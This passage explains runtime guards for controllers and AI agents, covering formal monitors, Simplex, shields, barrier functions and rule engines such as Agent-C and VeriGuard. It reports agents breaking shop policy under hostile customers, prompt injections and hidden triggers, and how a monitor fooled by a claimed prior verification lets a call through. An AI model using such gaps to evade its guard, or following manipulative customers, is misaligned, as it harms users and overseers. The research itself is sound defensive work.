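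The theorem's conclusion is still true of the real ball, which bounces lower each time, but the proof no longer supports that conclusion because it rests on a false assumption. The remedy is to prove a more general result that allows for energy loss. Mitsch and Platzer likewise treat frequent failures of the model monitor as a sign that engineers should revise the formal model.

Platzer also imagines someone taking the file that contains the ball model, renaming it "car", and proving the model again. The proof would succeed, but no car would be any safer. Comparing the model with measurements from a real car would expose the mistake.

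### A robot in a corridor

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, apply the method to a robot that must not hit walls or other obstacles in a corridor. The formal model has a distance d to the nearest obstacle, a top speed V and a longest time ε between decisions. The robot can always stop. If d ≥ εV, it can instead drive at any speed from 0 to V, and the distance then shrinks at that speed. The main condition of the controller monitor is:

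(d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0

If the robot's top speed is 0.5 metres per second and it makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, it needs at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 metres of clearance to drive.

| Distance | Requested speed | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.3 m/s | Allow | Enough clearance, and below the top speed |
| 0.50 m | 0.6 m/s | Refuse and stop | Above the top speed |
| 0.08 m | 0.3 m/s | Refuse and stop | Less than 0.1 m of clearance |
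| 0.08 m | 0 m/s | Allow | The robot can always stop |

The third decision is stricter than it needs to be. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot would travel only 0.06 metres before its next decision, less than the 0.08 metres available. The guard blocks the move because the formal model calculates the clearance from the top speed rather than the requested speed. A model that used the requested speed would allow the move, but it would need its own proof. Simplifying a model can make the proof easier but the guard more restrictive.

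Now suppose the robot measures a distance of 0.50 metres and, one interval later, 0.35 metres. Even at top speed it could have covered only 0.1 metres, so a decrease of 0.15 metres doesn't fit the model. Perhaps someone is walking towards the robot, or the sensor is faulty. In either case the proof no longer applies, and stopping might not prevent a collision.

Whether a monitor reports this depends on how closely it follows the model. An exact check would require the new distance to equal d − vt⁺, and it would reject the reading. It would also reject many harmless readings, because real sensors are always slightly wrong. Bohrer and colleagues instead check the weaker condition d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺), which is all their safety proof needs. It means the robot has room to continue at its present speed until the interval ends. With the numbers above, the required distance is never more than 0.1 metres,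 so a reading of 0.35 metres passes. The weaker check produces fewer false alarms, but it doesn't warn of an approaching obstacle until the obstacle is close.

A guard of this kind is also useful when a controller is too large to include in the formal model. Platzer gives the example of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that chooses its advice from a computed table. Writing that table as a hybrid program would have taken about half a trillion cases.

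### From real numbers to machine code

The monitors so far use real numbers with unlimited precision, which a processor can't store. Rounding could make a comparison come out wrong, and a compiler could introduce further errors. VeriPhy, the tool that Bohrer and colleagues built, closes these gaps with a chain of proofs:

1. **The formal model.** KeYmaera X checks the proof that the model is safe.
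2. **The guard program.** VeriPhy generates a program that gets a decision from the untrusted controller, checks it, substitutes the fallback if necessary, and then checks the next measurements. KeYmaera X proves this program safe, still using real numbers.
3. **Machine arithmetic.** A pair of 32-bit integers replaces each real number, one as a lower bound and one as an upper bound. A comparison can now be true, false or unknown. A proof in Isabelle/HOL, another theorem prover, shows that "true" and "false" are always correct for the underlying real numbers.
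4. **Machine code.** VeriPhy writes the guard program in a language called CakeML, whose compiler has its own correctness proof. A third prover, HOL4, checks that the CakeML program matches the guard program, and the compiler produces code for ARM or x64 processors.

If the guard can't determine whether a controller check passes, it uses the fallback. For example, if the robot's clearance is known only to be between 0.098 and 0.102 metres and the limit is 0.1, the robot stops. Imprecise arithmetic can therefore cause an unnecessary stop but can't let an unsafe decision through.

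The final theorem covers the machine code and guarantees that the robot's state is safe unless the program runs out of memory or reports that the physics has departed from the model. The theorem assumes that the sensors and motors behave as specified. The program reaches them through six external functions, and about 150 lines of HOL4 describe what those functions should do. The user has to write the functions and make sure they match the description.

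The trusted base also contains the cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL (about 12,000 lines of code), a solver for real arithmetic, and hand-made translations between the two provers. The untrusted controller must be unable to write to the guard's memory, which is Anderson's requirement that a guard be tamper-proof. Bohrer and colleagues reduced their reliance on KeYmaera X by building a separate verified program that rechecks its proofs. Rechecking took 6.5 seconds for the robot.

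The proof for the CakeML program makes the particularly strong assumption that every sensor reading is exact, although the arithmetic could in principle represent a range of possible values. But the laser sensor on the test robot could be wrong by 3 centimetres.

### Case studies and robot tests

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for existing formal models of cars, trains and robots. The table shows the controller monitors that KeYmaera X produced without human help. A monitor's size is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in its formula.

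| Formal model | Steps in the safety proof | Size of the monitor | Time to derive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Cruise control | 969 | 78 | 3.3 s |
| Speed limit control | 410 | 163 | 2.1 s |
| Ground robot | 3,350 | 108 | 23.4 s |

These formulas are small enough to evaluate in every control cycle. An older version of the tool produced a monitor with 2,452 operators for speed limit control, because it repeated similar conditions in many branches of the proof.

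Mitsch and Platzer derived the other two kinds of monitor for fewer case studies. KeYmaera X could derive a model monitor only for the water tank, because it did not yet support all the differential equations in the other case studies. The older tool produced model monitors for cruise control and speed limit control, but the speed limit monitor had 19,850 operators. They derived a prediction monitor, which gives the strongest guarantee, only for the water tank, and had to guide 31 of the 135 proof steps by hand.

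Bohrer and colleagues tested their machine code on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot based on a Raspberry Pi computer. Its top speed was 25 centimetres per second and each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, so it needed 5.5 centimetres of clearance to drive. It started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second.

The experiments used two controllers, one that stopped the robot correctly by itself and a deliberately faulty one that sped up to the maximum near the obstacle. The guard overrode the faulty controller about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. The robot also stopped in time when an obstacle moved towards it, and it followed an obstacle that moved away. In simulations, the guard detected hostile obstacles and large sensor disturbances as departures from the model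 and switched to the fallback, although the proof no longer guaranteed safety at that point.

The tests show that the guard can run on cheap hardware without stopping the robot from doing its job, but they covered only one slow robot driving in a straight line. Bohrer and colleagues report that there were no excessive false alarms, but they give no rate.

### Uncertain sensors

Engineers can include known errors in the formal model from the start. In the 2016 paper, Mitsch and Platzer do this for the tank. The measured level xₛ can be wrong by up to u, the real flow can be up to d times the requested flow, and the clock can run slow by a fraction c. The permitted inflow becomes:

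(m − xₛ − u)(1 − c)/(dε)

With a measured level of 0.5, a sensor error of 0.05, a flow factor of 1.1 and a clock that is 2% slow, the limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.20.

The monitor is harder to adapt than the controller because it never receives the true level. In the 2018 paper's method, engineers prove before deployment that the controller's decisions are safe for every true value consistent with a measurement. At run time, the monitor checks that the model could have reached a value near the second measurement from at least one possible true value near the first.

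This check misses slow drift if it compares only two measurements at a time. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of an aircraft measuring another aircraft's speed, which the model assumes is constant. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. A sequence of readings that rises by 0.08 each time therefore passes every check, even though the speed is clearly not constant.

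Their solution is to keep a running range of possible true values and narrow it with each reading:

| Reading | Range allowed by this reading | Range allowed by all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | None |

After the fourth reading, no constant speed can explain the measurements, so the monitor reports a divergence. It doesn't have to store the whole history, because the range contains all the necessary information.

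Mitsch and Platzer tested the monitors in simulations with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With uncertain sensors, the tank monitor passed 93% of the steps that fitted the model, and 94% of the steps it passed did fit. Sensor error hid some small departures. A monitor for train control passed 98% of the fitting steps. The aircraft monitor passed 81%, though in just five short runs. If every alarm triggered the fallback, false alarms on even 2% of steps would interrupt a machine often.

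Sensor uncertainty also makes the monitors larger. For a model of robot collision avoidance, the formula grew to 10,980 operators, and quantifier elimination alone took about 19 minutes. This step runs only once, before deployment, but it limits how complex the formal model can be.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) extends this approach to machines that engineers understand less well in advance, whose formal models contain unknown functions. Engineers prove safety once for a family of models, using adjustable bounds on the unknown functions. The guard tightens those bounds at run time as it collects observations, so it can become less restrictive without a new proof.

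Two other papers apply the same logic to self-driving vehicles. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses ModelPlex formulas for a car controlled by a neural network. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines a proof about a formal model with runtime monitoring for part of Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles.

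## What does a guard do in place of a blocked action?

A guard can block an email and leave everything as it was, but when it blocks a steering command, the car keeps moving in its old direction. A guard on a moving system therefore needs a fallback, and has to start it early enough for the fallback to work.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. As with the self-driving car whose monitor had to check its stopping distance, the guard must keep this car out of every state from which it can no longer stop in time.

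They work out such limits for a 100-litre water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule, but 6 litres could enter before it may close again, bringing the level to 100. The guard therefore prohibits opening the valve above 93 litres. The tank can lose 3 litres during the three seconds the valve must stay closed, so the guard also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

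Ray's guards for AI agents can wait until the agent attempts the action that would complete a violation, because nothing happens in that formal model unless the agent acts, whereas here the water keeps flowing whatever the guard does.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler, trusted one. A decision module lets the untrusted controller run and switches to the trusted one if necessary. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) describe it as a way to install new control software while a plant is running, and apply it to a machine used to make semiconductors. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

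The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The module must switch while the trusted controller can still bring the system back to rest without breaking a limit on the way. The set of states from which the controller can bring the system back to rest is called its region of attraction. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that engineers can find such a region with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and falls as the controller settles the system.

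Suppose a cart must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a track. Its position is x, its velocity is v, and the trusted controller sets the acceleration to −x − v, which pulls the cart towards the centre and slows it down. Let V = x² + v². Under this controller, V changes at the rate 2xv + 2v(−x − v) = −2v², so it never rises. Every state with V ≤ 1 has x between −1 and 1. If the trusted controller takes over while V ≤ 1, the cart therefore stays within 1 metre of the centre.

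At x = 0.6 and v = 0.7, V is 0.85 and the untrusted controller can continue. If v is 0.9 instead, V is 1.17, so the module should already have switched. If V can rise by 0.1 between two checks, the module has to switch when V reaches 0.9.

This boundary is stricter than necessary. From x = 0.6 and v = 0.9, the trusted controller would turn the cart round at about 0.90 metres, but this choice of V isn't enough to prove it. Better functions are hard to find. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that finding a barrier function, a related way to mark off a safe region, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The trusted controller also has to settle the system in time, which many designs don't guarantee.

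A guard can also compute the boundary at run time. The 2022 paper's guard calculates every position a vehicle could reach over a short period, and switches if any of them touches an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also constructs safe regions at run time, for systems with several candidate controllers.

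### Solving a game in advance

Bloem and colleagues proposed a guard called a shield in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted it to controllers that learn by trial and error. Engineers supply a safety specification and a coarse formal model of the environment with a finite number of states. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the system and the environment. In each round the environment makes a move, such as changing the water level, and the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state.

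To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all the safe states. It removes any state in which the environment can make a move that leaves the system with no action leading to a remaining state. Removing one state can cause others to fail the same test, so the algorithm repeats this step until no more states need to be removed. The shield then allows every action that leads to a remaining state and blocks the rest. The game for the water tank has 602 states, and computing its shield took less than a second.

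A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the controller's choice and replace that choice if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works even with a controller that nobody can modify. The controller can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the coarse model, allowing it could lead to a violation whatever the controller did afterwards. This guarantee holds only while the model is accurate. If the real tank does something the model rules out, the algorithm counts the game as won and the shield may allow any action from then on, so a separate monitor has to detect the divergence.

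Planning for the worst case can also be too strict, because on a slippery floor almost any step near a hazard might end badly. Jansen and colleagues proposed probabilistic shields in 2020, which tolerate a limited risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests them on a simulated agent that can slip into lava. The shields compute the risk of each action in each state and apply a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, which keeps the agent away from the lava. A few violations still occurred during training. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

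### Changing the request as little as possible

A control barrier function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The guard requires that h never fall faster than αh, where α is a constant the designer chooses. The system can therefore approach the edge quickly from far away but only slowly from nearby. Of all the commands that meet this condition, the guard picks the one closest to the controller's request.

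For the robot in the corridor, h can be the clearance d. Driving at speed v reduces d at the rate v, so the condition is v ≤ αd. With α = 1 per second and a clearance of 0.08 metres, the limit is 0.08 metres per second. The guard reduces a request for 0.3 metres per second to 0.08 and leaves a request for 0.05 unchanged. The guard that Bohrer and colleagues built would have responded to the request for 0.3 by stopping the robot.

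A robot that always drives at the limit has a clearance of 0.08 × e^(−t) metres after t seconds, which is about 0.03 metres after one second and never reaches zero. This assumes that the guard adjusts the speed continuously. If the guard acts only every 0.2 seconds, the robot can travel 0.2αd between decisions, which is more than the clearance d if α is above 5. With α = 10, for example, the limit at 0.08 metres is 0.8 metres per second. The robot could then drive at its top speed of 0.5 metres per second and travel 0.1 metres before the next decision, which is more than its clearance.

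The calculation also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) note that control barrier functions do not guarantee that commands stay within the machine's physical limits. With α = 1, a car 20 metres from a wall may drive at 20 metres per second. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second each second, it needs 25 metres to stop. The car's h has to account for this braking distance.

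### Training a controller with the guard in place

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. Engineers can add the guard after training or keep it on throughout. According to Platzer, adding it afterwards puts the controller in different conditions from those it learned in, but a controller trained with a guard may come to rely on it.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured both effects on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight, where the maximum score was 250. Their guard uses a formal model of the drone to look ahead and makes the smallest correction that keeps a safe path available. Some of the controllers also lost points during training whenever the guard corrected them.

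| Training | Score with the guard | Score without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Guard, small penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Guard, penalty ten times larger | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The small-penalty controller depended almost completely on the guard. The larger penalty removed most of that dependence, but every controller broke the limits at least sometimes with the guard off. The gain in score from training with the guard is modest, since scores varied by about 14 to 17 points and a controller trained without the guard but with a penalty for violations reached 210.3. The guard had a much larger effect on safety during training, when 0.22% of steps broke a limit with the guard, compared with 82.8% without it.

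The guard also reduced chattering, in which the machine jerks back and forth because the controller keeps choosing unsafe actions and the guard keeps correcting them. On a real drone, training with the guard raised the score from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375, though training with only a penalty for violations raised it to 311.7.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect guard does not lower the best long-run performance achievable by safe behaviour, provided it stays on during both training and deployment. A perfect guard changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. The controller can therefore still behave in any safe way and earn the same reward as before. Whatever the controller learns is also safe once it passes through the guard, so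 the best behaviour under the guard is the best safe behaviour.

Exact methods can't compute such a guard for systems with more than about six continuous variables, so Oh and colleagues approximated it with neural networks. One version judged safety from a learned score and allowed some violations. Another version simulated the fallback before allowing each action, to check that the vehicle could still stop. It had no violations in two simulated driving tasks.

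In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a learned guard on four-legged robots that race to reach each other's end of a field. A controller trained with the guard won 76.5% of its simulated games. Four others that received the same guard only at deployment won between 40.5% and 53.5% and were similarly safe. In an attack-and-defence version of the game, adding the guard at deployment cut one controller's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. The controllers that received the guard only at deployment had learned to avoid violations by other methods, so the timing of the guard may not explain the whole difference. Even the best controller broke a safety rule in 10% of its racing games, because the learned guard was imperfect.

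A guard can also make a controller too cautious. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) used ModelPlex monitors to restrict a simulated car that was learning to follow another car. They tested it from 12,848 starting positions. The car never crashed, but it fell behind and lost the other car in 12,375 cases and followed it properly in only 473. A car trained without the guard crashed in 10,492 cases, fell behind in 2,284 and followed properly in 72. Fulton and Platzer write that the guarded car fell behind less often, but their figures show the opposite.

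### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has guarded F-16 fighters since 2014. According to the aviation site Fighter Sweep, it continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile. If a crash is imminent, it takes control and pulls the aircraft out of the dive. It was designed mainly for pilots who have lost consciousness or don't realise where they are heading, so a warning alone may not help them.

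Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground and states that the system can prevent 98% of those deaths. The 98% figure is a developer's estimate, but individual cases support the claim that the system saves pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out under high acceleration and survived because the system flew the recovery.

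A guard that pulled up too readily would disrupt low-level flying, and pilots might switch it off. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, says the system must activate only when needed to prevent a collision, so it acts late. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early save in which the system "kicked on at the very last possible second" during a steep attack dive. Fighter Sweep reports that an older system that only gave warnings had a reputation for nuisance alarms.

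Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers flew 141 hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service. The tests and the saves are good evidence that the fallback works, but a count of saves doesn't measure how often the system pulls up unnecessarily. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined version that also prevents collisions between aircraft, so the guard has to predict another pilot's movements as well as account for the terrain.

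Auto GCAS checks the flight path and not the pilot, so the same mechanism could guard an AI pilot. Its record of saving 13 human pilots would not necessarily carry over, because those pilots did not intend to fly into the ground, whereas a learned controller might constantly fly close to the boundary if that earned a reward. The override would also have to change. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system, which is sensible when the pilot may know better, but giving an untrusted controller the same power would violate Anderson's requirement that a guard be tamper-proof.

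### Fallbacks for software agents

A software agent usually doesn't keep moving when a guard refuses an action, so its designers have more choice in how the guard responds. The table shows four possible responses to the agent's attempt to email Alice a whole confidential report instead of just its public fields.

| Response | What happens to the email | What the response needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
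| Refuse | It stays unsent, and the agent can try again | A current state that is safe to stay in | An unfinished task |
| Rewrite | The guard sends only the public fields | A rule for choosing a substitute | A result that nobody asked for |
| Ask a person | It waits for a decision | Someone with the time and knowledge to judge | Delay, or careless approval |
| Roll back | Nothing can recall it once Alice has it | Effects that the guard can undo | Effects outside the guard's reach |

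Refusing the action is the simplest response and often the best, but it can do harm halfway through a task. Suppose an agent replaces a customer's password by cancelling the old one and then issuing a new one. If the guard refuses only the second step, the customer is locked out. To prevent this, the guard has to check that the second step will be allowed before it permits the first.

Rewriting works well for the robot because 0.08 metres per second is clearly the closest safe speed to 0.3. Most tool calls have no such measure of closeness. If only 10 is left under a daily cap, a guard could reduce a transfer of 20 to 10, but paying half an invoice may be worse than paying none of it. The guard should tell the agent about the change, or the agent will plan its next steps as if it had paid in full.

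A guard can ask a person to approve the action, which suits actions that are rare, expensive and hard to reverse. The person needs to see the actual recipient and contents, not just the agent's description of them. The guard also has to check the action again after approval, because another transfer may have used up the cap in the meantime.

Rolling back an action lets the agent continue without waiting, and the guard can judge the results instead of predicting them. Tether, for example, uses a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, so that it can discard a command's effects. Rollback suits changes to files better than payments or messages.

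### When the fallback does harm

A fallback can be dangerous if it starts for the wrong reason. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Pushing the nose down is the right response to an approaching stall, but these aircraft were not stalling. Stopping for an obstacle that isn't there is also dangerous for a car on a motorway, though it is harmless for a robot in a corridor.

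If designers know a sensor's maximum error, they can subtract it, as Mitsch and Platzer did for their water tank. If the robot's distance readings can be wrong by 0.03 metres, the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.03), and the speed limit at a measured distance of 0.08 metres falls from 0.08 to 0.05 metres per second. This doesn't help with a broken sensor, whose error has no known bound.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex was designed for software faults. A physical fault, such as damage to an aircraft's wing, can change how the machine responds, so the trusted controller may no longer work either. They propose a more robust architecture for cases where software and hardware fail together.

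Fulton and Platzer's guard lifts its restrictions after a mismatch, since the proof that justified them no longer applies. In a test that randomly shifted the car's position in 5% of steps, the controller trained for 100,000 steps crashed from 5 starting positions. With shifts in 50% of steps, crashes rose to 41, or 34 if the controller was rewarded for returning to conditions that fit the formal model. Platzer describes a later method that starts with several plausible models. The guard allows only actions that are safe under all of them, and discards a model when its predictions are wrong. The method still requires that at least one model be right, or that engineers can correct one without losing its proof.

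## How are rules written and enforced for an AI agent's tool calls?

A tool call reaches the guard as a function name with labelled arguments, such as `get_order_details(order_id = "W8855135")`, so the guard can read exactly what the agent proposes. Writing the rules is the difficult part, because companies state their policies in ordinary language and someone has to turn them into conditions that software can evaluate.

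In one task from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs for AI agents, a shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. A customer called Sofia Li asks to return a camera and gives her order number. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, ran this task with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent is following a written policy. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking who the customer was.

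The shop's rule is a safety property, and a guard can enforce it by recording whether a lookup has succeeded and which customer it found. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* describes an early guard of this general kind, which checks the agent's current state against a list of security rules before each action and raises an error if a rule prohibits the action. Later designs differ in how people write the rules, when the guard checks them and how much they prove about the result.

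### Triggers, checks and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. A rule for the shop could look like this:

```
rule @authenticate_first
trigger get_order_details
check !user_authenticated
enforce stop
end
```

In AgentSpec, a rule's trigger is an event, such as a proposed call, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. Its check is a list of conditions that must all be true for the rule to take effect. Its enforcement can stop the task, ask the user for approval, carry out a fixed action, or report the violation to the language model so that it can plan again. AgentSpec plugs into LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and examines each action before it runs.

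Wang and colleagues test their rules but don't prove anything about them. Each condition is a Python function that takes the user's request and the agent's steps so far, and the rule is only as reliable as that function. A careless version of `user_authenticated` might accept any earlier lookup, including one that failed or found a different customer.

The first test used an agent that writes and runs code. Wang and colleagues gave it 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files, and wrote the rules from the dataset's descriptions of those risks. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report a rate of over 90%, which is consistent with these figures if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. They also reviewed the flagged programs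 as a user would, and let 58 run because they were harmless.

The second test used a household robot agent and ten kinds of hazard. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the agent pour liquid only onto listed objects such as houseplants, covered 96 dangerous scenarios. The third test used a simulated self-driving car that had previously broken the law in eight scenarios. With rules adopted from earlier work, the car obeyed the law in all eight.

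These results show that the language can express many useful rules and checking them takes only a few milliseconds. The results are weaker evidence about risks nobody has described in advance, because the authors knew the categories when they wrote the rules. A later system, Pro2Guard, is designed to predict violations from recorded behaviour instead.

### Checking a call while the language model writes it

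Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, has a language for rules about the order of calls. Their rule for the shop says that before any call to `get_order_details`, the agent must have called `find_user_id_by_email`, and the ID it returned must belong to the owner of the order. In logic, the main condition is:

∀t. tool(t) = get_order_details → ∃t′ < t. (tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t)))

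Here t and t′ are positions in the trace. The table shows how the rule applies to a series of proposed calls.

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Sofia Li's order | Block | No earlier lookup |
| Look up a mistyped email address | Allow | The rule doesn't restrict lookups |
| Read Sofia Li's order | Block | The lookup found no user |
| Look up the correct email address | Allow | The rule doesn't restrict lookups |
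| Read Sofia Li's order | Allow | The ID matches the order's owner |
| Read another customer's order | Block | The ID doesn't match |

Agent-C makes each decision with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. It gives the solver the rule and the trace so far, with the proposed call added at the end. The solver looks for a complete trace that starts this way and satisfies the rule. If the agent has read an order without an earlier lookup, no such trace exists, because a later lookup wouldn't satisfy the rule. In Ray's terms, the solver checks whether the trace is still a good prefix.

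This check happens while the language model is producing the call. With an open-weight model, whose internal probabilities are available, Agent-C can discard a non-compliant call and have the model write another from the same point. Commercial providers don't expose all of those probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error message for the model instead of making a call. The model chooses the substitute for a blocked action, but the solver has to accept it.

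Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C is sound, meaning that a compliant trace still complies after any tool call Agent-C returns. Agent-C returns a call only when the solver confirms that the call complies, so a solver timeout can block a compliant call but can't allow a violation. The proof assumes that the functions that read the shop's database are correct and that no other process changes the data while the agent is working. A real shop's database changes constantly, so an order could change between the check and the call.

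A second theorem covers complete runs, but only those that end normally. The rule language can also express liveness properties, such as a requirement that the agent eventually close any file it opens, but Agent-C can't enforce them. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, the run ends in an error state that the theorem excludes.

The evaluation used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with a language model playing the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy, for example by cancelling someone else's order. The table gives the retail results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, averaged over three trials.

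| Guard | Ordinary tasks that followed the policy | Ordinary tasks that followed the policy and succeeded | Hostile tasks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

Without a guard, stronger language models also broke the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 29.4% of the hostile retail tasks and GPT-5 in 3.9%, and Agent-C reduced both figures to zero. Agent-C also increased Qwen3-32B's average time on an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

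The soundness theorem predicts the 100% compliance, so that result mainly confirms that the software works. The absence of harm is somewhat more independent evidence, because Kamath and colleagues listed the harmful calls by hand for each hostile task. The comparison with AgentSpec is less certain, because they wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves and those rules could have caused some of the violations. But they do identify a real difference between the languages. AgentSpec has no built-in way to refer to data held by the tools, such as who owns an order.

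### Proving the policy code in advance

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does most of its work before the agent starts. A language model reads a description of the agent and a security request written in ordinary language, then writes a Python function that allows or refuses an action and a set of formal constraints on that function. The system also checks the request for ambiguities and prompts the user to resolve them, or uses the most plausible reading if no user is available.

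VeriGuard then runs automatically generated tests on the function and passes it to Nagini, a program verifier for Python. Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form {pre} p {post}, which means that if the precondition holds when program p starts, the postcondition holds when it ends. For the shop, p could take the arguments `authenticated`, `customer_id` and `order_owner`, and return "allow" only if `authenticated` is true and the other two match. The postcondition could be that whenever p returns "allow", `authenticated` is true. If the proof fails, VeriGuard sends Nagini's error report back to the language model, which revises the code.

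At run time, VeriGuard gets the values for the function's arguments from another language model, which reads the agent's input, output and context. The proof doesn't cover this step. If a customer writes "your colleague has already verified me" and the language model sets `authenticated` to true, the proved function will allow the call without violating the proof. Agent-C avoids this problem by taking the value from the output of the lookup tool. VeriGuard's approach is more flexible because it can handle unstructured text, but it puts a language model back into the trusted base.

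Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which tests agents against planted instructions, corrupted memory and hidden triggers. They compared it with a plain guardrail, a language model that gets the same information and decides directly whether an action is acceptable. No attack succeeded against either defence, but VeriGuard interfered less with the agents' work.

| Agent's language model | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Tasks completed with the plain guardrail | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
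|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard also reports results with its steps added one at a time. The first version of the policy code cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the next steps brought it to zero before the formal proof was added. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the proof stopped any attacks, although a proof could matter for cases the benchmark doesn't contain.

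VeriGuard made the right decision every time on a benchmark of access to hospital databases. On another benchmark, with rules about what particular users may do on websites, it caught 99% to 100% of the prohibited actions, but 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked should have been allowed.

The guard's response to a violation made a large difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the whole task stopped every attack but left no tasks completed. Explaining the violation to the agent and asking for a new plan preserved 62.1% of tasks, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because the agent could still carry out an unsafe action. Explaining the violation and also blocking the call gave the best results.

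### Policy engines on commercial platforms

Commercial platforms can also place the check outside the language model. Amazon uses Cedar, a language for access-control rules, in the policy component of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. *AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on generating access-control policies with a verifier's help, cites a May 2026 AWS Security Blog post on why Amazon chose Cedar for AgentCore.

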